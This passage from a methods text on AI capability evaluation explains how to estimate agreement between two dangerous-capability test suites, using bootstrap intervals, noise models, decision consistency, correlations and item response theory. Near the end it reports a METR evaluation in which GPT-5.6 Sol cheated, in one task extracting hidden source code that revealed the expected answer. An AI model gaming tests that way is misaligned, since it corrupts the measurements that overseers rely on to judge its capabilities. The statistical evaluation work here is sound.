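or −5 to 25 points. The evaluator can't rule out that the first suite usually gives the later warning, however many checkpoints each run supplied. Six runs with the same average and standard deviation would give 4 to 16 points.

The cluster bootstrap's apparent improvement with three runs is misleading. It draws the run with the smallest gap all three times in 1 of 27 resamples, or 3.7%. This is more than 2.5%, so the lower limit is always the smallest gap. By the same reasoning, the upper limit is always the largest, which makes the interval 4 to 16 points. Such an interval misses the true median gap whenever all three runs fall on the same side of it. This happens a quarter of the time, so the real coverage is 75%. With six runs, the range from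 the smallest gap to the largest covers the median 97% of the time.

*ATMA* (2026) describes three training runs of the same design that ended with almost equal errors on short texts (2.8126, 2.8128 and 2.8160) but errors of 10.77, 9.90 and 4.07 on very long ones. As far as the developers could tell, the runs differed only in hardware settings and random starting point. Two suites that depend on different abilities could likewise have a short gap in one run and a long gap in a similar run.

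Few developers will have six comparable frontier runs, but they could practise the method on small models. Heineman and colleagues trained twenty models with about a billion parameters and published benchmark results for 3,200 of their checkpoints. Ten of the models differed in their random starting point and ten in the order of their training data. An evaluator could pick two of the benchmarks, set a threshold on each and see how much the gap varies across the twenty runs. The gaps between dangerous capability suites would probably vary more across runs from different developers, because those runs also differ in data and design.

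## Estimating agreement from scores instead of verdicts

A two-by-two table leaves out how far each model was from the thresholds. Suppose each suite in the running example has 40 tasks, which a model either passes or fails, and 20 passes put the model above the threshold. These invented scores produce the same verdicts as before:

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
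| Passes on first suite | 32 | 29 | 25 | 22 | 18 | 15 | 12 | 7 |
| Passes on second suite | 26 | 31 | 22 | 19 | 10 | 18 | 12 | 6 |

An analysis of the scores can use differences that don't change the verdicts. Model 4 missed the second suite's threshold by one task. If it had passed only two tasks on that suite, its verdict would be the same, but the gap between its two scores would suggest that the suites measure different abilities. Models 2 and 3 are both above that threshold, but model 3 would drop below it with three fewer passes and model 2 only with twelve fewer.

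### Noise within one suite

A model's score usually changes when someone runs the suite again. A model with a 52% chance of passing each of 40 tasks passes 20.8 on average, which is above the threshold, but by the binomial distribution it passes 19 or fewer in 34% of runs. The chance that two runs give the same verdict is therefore 0.66² + 0.34², or 55%, compared with 50% for two coin tosses. For a model with a 70% chance on each task, the chance of matching verdicts is more than 99%.

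This calculation treats every task as equally uncertain, but in practice a few tasks cause most of the noise. *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, ran the same model five times on 32 test points. The model passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. *WatchPoint* (2026), another coding test, compared two identical runs at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness from a model's output, but 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) still switched between pass and fail. In a second pair of runs, with a different model, the pass rate on one project fell from 60% to 25%.

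If a model passes a task with probability *p*, two runs differ on it with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so the share of tasks whose result changes between runs can be used to estimate the noise in the score. At *WatchPoint*'s rate of change, the score on a 40-task suite would have a standard deviation of about 1.5 tasks between runs, compared with 3.2 if the model had about a 50% chance of passing every task. A model that passes 20.8 tasks on average would then fall below the threshold in about 20% of runs, and two runs would give the same verdict about 68% of the time.

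Adding tasks reduces the noise but doesn't remove it. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts by three models to fix the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run, with standard deviations above 1.5 points even at temperature 0.

Rerunning the same tasks also misses the error from the choice of tasks, since the model might do better or worse on another 40 tasks on the same subject. If the developer of a suite drew its tasks at random from a large pool, the first calculation covers both sources of error, so 55% is the better guide to how often two equivalent suites with different tasks would agree about this model.

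Noise also limits how well two different suites can agree. For each model, let *q* be its chance of an "above" verdict minus its chance of a "below" verdict. Two runs of one suite then agree with probability (1 + *q*²)/2, and two suites with independent noise agree with probability (1 + *q*₁*q*₂)/2. If *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the suites' average rates of agreement with themselves and *A*₁₂ is their agreement with each other, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

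2*A*₁₂ − 1 ≤ √((2*A*₁ − 1)(2*A*₂ − 1))

Two suites can therefore agree with each other more often than the noisier one agrees with itself, but not more often than the steadier one does. For example, suppose the first suite always gives the right verdict and the second does so 90% of the time. They agree on 90% of models, although two runs of the second suite agree only 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). If an evaluator finds 80% agreement between two suites, noise could explain nearly all of the disagreement if their ceiling was 82%, but very little of it if the ceiling was 99%.

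### Decision consistency from a single sitting

Schools and licensing boards have the same problem with pass marks, because they rarely make people sit an exam twice. Educational researchers have therefore developed ways to estimate from one sitting how often a second would give the same result. *Classification Consistency and Accuracy Under the Compound Multinomial Model* (Lee, 2005) defines this consistency as the agreement between classifications from two randomly parallel forms, or versions of the test with equivalent questions.

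The simplest method, which Lee traces to Subkoviak in 1976, treats each examinee's observed share of correct answers as their true rate. It uses that rate to calculate the probability *f* that the examinee would pass a parallel form, which gives a consistency of *f*² + (1 − *f*)². The consistency of the test is the average over examinees.

This method works for eight models because it doesn't need to estimate how ability varies among them. Model 4 passed 19 of 40 tasks on the second suite, which gives it about a 44% chance of an "above" verdict on a parallel version. Its consistency is 51%, so its "below" verdict is close to chance. Averaged over the eight models, consistency is 88% for the first suite and 84% for the second. The same pass probabilities predict an average agreement of 82% between parallel versions of the two suites. The observed 87.5% is therefore about as high as noise of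 this size allows, and the disagreement about model 4 is no evidence that the suites measure different things.

These figures are probably a little high. Observed scores contain noise, so they vary more than true scores do and make models look further from the threshold than they are. When Lee corrected for this in the results of 4,178 students on a science test with four grades, the estimated consistency fell only from 0.727 to 0.721. But the correction relied on an estimate of the test's reliability, and eight models would give a poor one.

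Many suites award partial credit, so their scores don't follow a binomial distribution. In *Estimating the Consistency and Accuracy of Classifications Based on Test Scores*, Livingston and Lewis (1995) handle this by using the score's reliability to find an effective test length, the number of right-or-wrong questions that would be equivalent to the real test. They then fit a four-parameter beta distribution to the examinees' true scores and calculate how often two forms of the test would agree. In their checks, the estimates were usually within one percentage point of the actual values. But four parameters are too many to estimate from eight models. For suites with partial credit, repeated runs are a more direct way to measure the noise.

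Lee also found that consistency was lowest when many students scored at the pass mark. Except at extreme pass marks, kappa was highest there. Moving a threshold to where there are few models can therefore raise a suite's measured consistency while lowering its kappa.

### From a correlation to an agreement rate

Agreement between two suites can also be estimated from the correlation between their scores, given a model of how the scores vary together. *Tetrachoric Correlations and the Pearson Package* (de Leeuw, 2009) describes one that Karl Pearson introduced in 1900. In this model, the two scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation *r*, and a threshold on each score divides the distribution into the four cells of a two-by-two table.

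The result is simplest when both thresholds are at the medians, so that half of all models are above each. Rescale both scores to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and call the first *X*. The second is then *rX* + √(1 − *r*²)*Z*, where *Z* is an independent normal variable. Plotted as *X* against *Z*, the models form a circular cloud, so any wedge from the centre contains a share of them proportional to its angle. The models above both thresholds fill a wedge of 90° plus arcsin(*r*). UBC's *Some hints for Problem 4, Assignment 4*, a university exercise, sets out the same derivation and arrives at

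P(both above) = 1/4 + arcsin(*r*)/2π

with the angle in radians. By symmetry, the share below both thresholds is the same. Adding the two gives the agreement rate, and since chance agreement is 0.5, kappa follows directly:

agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

κ = 2 arcsin(*r*)/π

The scores of the eight models have a correlation of 0.90. The arcsine of 0.9 is 1.12, so the estimated agreement is 86% and kappa is 0.71, close to the 87.5% and 0.75 from the verdicts.

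Using scores instead of verdicts gives a narrower interval for agreement. Fisher's method converts *r* to *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)), which is roughly normal with a standard error of 1/√(*n* − 3). Here *z* is 1.47 and the standard error is 0.447, so the 95% interval for *z* runs from 0.60 to 2.35. This corresponds to an *r* between 0.53 and 0.98 and an agreement rate between 68% and 94%. The exact interval from seven matching verdicts in eight was about twice as wide, at 47% to 99.7%. For kappa, the interval from scores is 0.36 to 0.88, compared with 0.03 to 0.99 from enumerating the possible tables.

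Scores have a greater advantage in large samples. The variance of the agreement rate estimated from scores is about (1 − *r*²)/(π²*n*), which is 0.019/*n* when *r* is 0.9. The variance of the rate estimated from verdicts is 0.123/*n* for the same *r*. If the assumptions hold, one model's pair of scores gives about as much information as six models' pairs of verdicts.

### Assumptions behind the narrower interval

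The extra precision depends on assuming that the scores are jointly normal, that the thresholds' positions are known and that the models are independent. The eight models are too few to test any of these assumptions properly.

A single refusal can violate the first assumption. Suppose model 2 refuses every task on the second suite and scores 0 instead of 31. Percent agreement drops from 87.5% to 75%, because one verdict changes. The correlation drops from 0.90 to 0.34, which converts to an agreement rate of 61%. Although scores contain more information than verdicts, one misleading score can distort the estimate more than one misleading verdict. An evaluator should plot the two sets of scores before calculating a correlation.

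A threshold's exact position matters less when it is near the middle of the scores. In the example, the second threshold is 20 passes and the models average 18. If the population average is also 18, this gap lowers the estimated agreement only from 86% to about 84%.

The answer changes more if the thresholds are in the tail. De Leeuw's version of the model allows any pair of thresholds, although the simple formula no longer applies. If only the top tenth of models are above each threshold, the same correlation and interval give:

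| | Thresholds at the medians | Thresholds at the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 86% (68% to 94%) | 94% (87% to 97%) |
| Kappa | 0.71 (0.36 to 0.88) | 0.65 (0.27 to 0.85) |
| Positive agreement | 86% (68% to 94%) | 69% (35% to 87%) |

Percent agreement is higher in the tail, and its interval is narrower, because most models score far below both thresholds. But when one suite places a model above its threshold, the other does so only 69% of the time, and the true figure could be as low as 35%.

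The tail estimates also depend almost entirely on the assumption of normality. If a tenth of models are above a threshold, a sample of eight contains none of them 43% of the time. The calculation then uses the scores of models below the thresholds to predict what happens above them. This may be the only estimate available for a danger level that no model has reached, but it assumes that scores on the two suites are related in the same way among the most capable models as among weaker ones. The persuasion tests give reason to doubt this, because their rankings agreed modestly among small models and not at all among frontier ones.

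Related models widen the interval. If the effective number of models is five, the standard error of *z* rises to 0.71, and the interval for agreement at the medians becomes 53% to 96%.

Like kappa, the correlation depends on which models the evaluator includes, so it should come from the same range of models it will be used to predict.

### Item response theory

A total score doesn't show which tasks a model passed. Item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing, uses the result on every task. RAND used it to find which biology tasks still separated the models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied it on a much larger scale, to 192 language models and eight safety benchmarks. Those benchmarks measure conduct, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests or answers truthfully, but the same statistics apply to capability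 suites.

Their model gives each language model an ability θ and each task a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*. The probability of success is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

When ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. Discrimination, *a*, determines how sharply the probability of success rises around that point. If *a* is 2, a model succeeds 73% of the time when its ability is half a unit above the task's difficulty, and 27% of the time when it is half a unit below.

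A task's information about ability is *a*²P(1 − P), where *a* is the task's discrimination and P is the model's probability of passing. It is greatest when P is one half. The standard error of the ability estimate θ is one divided by the square root of the total information. If a model has a 50% chance of passing each of 40 tasks with a discrimination of 2, the total is 40 and the standard error is 0.16. If the chance is 95%, the total is 7.6 and the standard error is 0.36. An evaluator who cares about one threshold should therefore concentrate on tasks that a model at the threshold would pass about half the time.

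Choosing tasks well can greatly reduce testing. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried adaptive testing, in which each answer determines the next question. About ten questions were enough to estimate a model's full score on several of the benchmarks, at 1% to 3% of the usual cost. But Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, tested whether small selections of questions rank pairs of models as the full benchmark does, and found that ordering models with similar scores correctly at least 80% of the time often took as many as 250 questions. With that many questions, random selection did about as well as the specialised methods.

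Item-level data can also help explain a disagreement. If the tasks in two suites depend on the same ability, each suite's threshold corresponds to the value of θ at which a model's expected score equals that threshold. Apart from noise, the suites then disagree only about models whose ability lies between those two values.

The safety benchmarks depended on several abilities. A single one explained 47% of the variance between models, while three explained 77%. The three were strictness in refusing, truthfulness and a factor for context-dependent harm. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated negatively with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful.

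*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, similarly analyzed 100 models and more than 34,000 questions. It found that scores on WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, mainly reflected general reasoning, with a correlation of −0.89. The correlation was negative because the researchers scored a lack of hazardous knowledge as success. Such analysis can help show whether two suites agree only because both depend on general capability.

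### More tasks do not replace more models

The correlation of 0.89 between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench comes from 134 models. Its Fisher interval is 0.85 to 0.92, which converts to an agreement rate of 82% to 87% if each benchmark's threshold is at its median. Many of the models are related, so the real uncertainty is greater. With only eight models, the same correlation would give an agreement rate of 67% to 94%, even though the two benchmarks have 734 usable questions between them.

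More tasks bring each model's score closer to its true value. This removes disagreements due to noise and can raise the correlation if noise was lowering it. But the evaluator still has only eight examples of how the two suites relate, one per model. If eight models attempted an unlimited number of tasks and their scores on the two suites had a correlation of 0.8, the interval for agreement would still be 57% to 91%.

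Item response theory also needs many models, because it has to estimate each task's difficulty and discrimination as well as each model's ability. If all the more capable models pass a task and all the others fail it, the task's estimated discrimination grows without limit. If every model passes or every model fails, the task's difficulty has no finite estimate. Both problems are common with eight models, and the second is especially likely for the hardest tasks, which may matter most for a danger threshold.

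Even the large safety study had this problem. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models in half, fitted each half separately and picked the 25 tasks with the highest discrimination in the first half. In the second half, those tasks kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination on AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench. Adding priors, which pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values, raised the figures to 68% and 76%. With eight models, the priors would determine most of the result.

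An evaluator could instead estimate the tasks' properties from many small open models and apply those estimates to frontier models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that each new setting needs its own calibration and that the same tasks may not stay informative for future models. Ai2's analysis includes only models released by March 2025. Tasks that every small model fails would have no usable difficulty estimate.

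Item response theory can also predict results on tasks that a model hasn't attempted. In 79% of cases, Ai2's method correctly predicted whether a model would get a question right, compared with 70% for a simpler method based on the model's average score. This could help when a model hasn't attempted a few of a suite's tasks, as with GPT-5.2 Thinking and the four scenarios OpenAI added to Cyber Range. It can't supply a missing result for a whole suite, because the prediction would assume the relation between the two suites that the evaluator wants to measure.

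### When the scoring rule decides the verdict

Correlations and item response theory are useful only if people agree on what counts as a success. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to measure its time horizon, which is how long a task takes humans when the model completes it half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

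The estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored these attempts. The last column applies an invented threshold of 24 hours:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | Verdict at 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | below |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | above |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none stated | above |

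Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos under the standard scoring rule. If cheating counts as success, the estimate is more than twenty times as high. The scoring rule would therefore affect comparisons of scores or rankings as well as verdicts.

There is a case for each rule. A model that breaks into the test environment hasn't shown that it can do the software task, so counting the attempt as a success overstates its ability. Counting it as a failure may understate that ability, since the model might have solved the task honestly if it had tried. Discarding the attempts avoids both errors, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model. On a cyber suite, a model that finds and exploits a flaw in the test environment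 may be showing the skill the suite is meant to measure.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. An evaluator who includes such a model in a comparison of suites should choose one rule for both suites in advance, then repeat the calculation under the other two.
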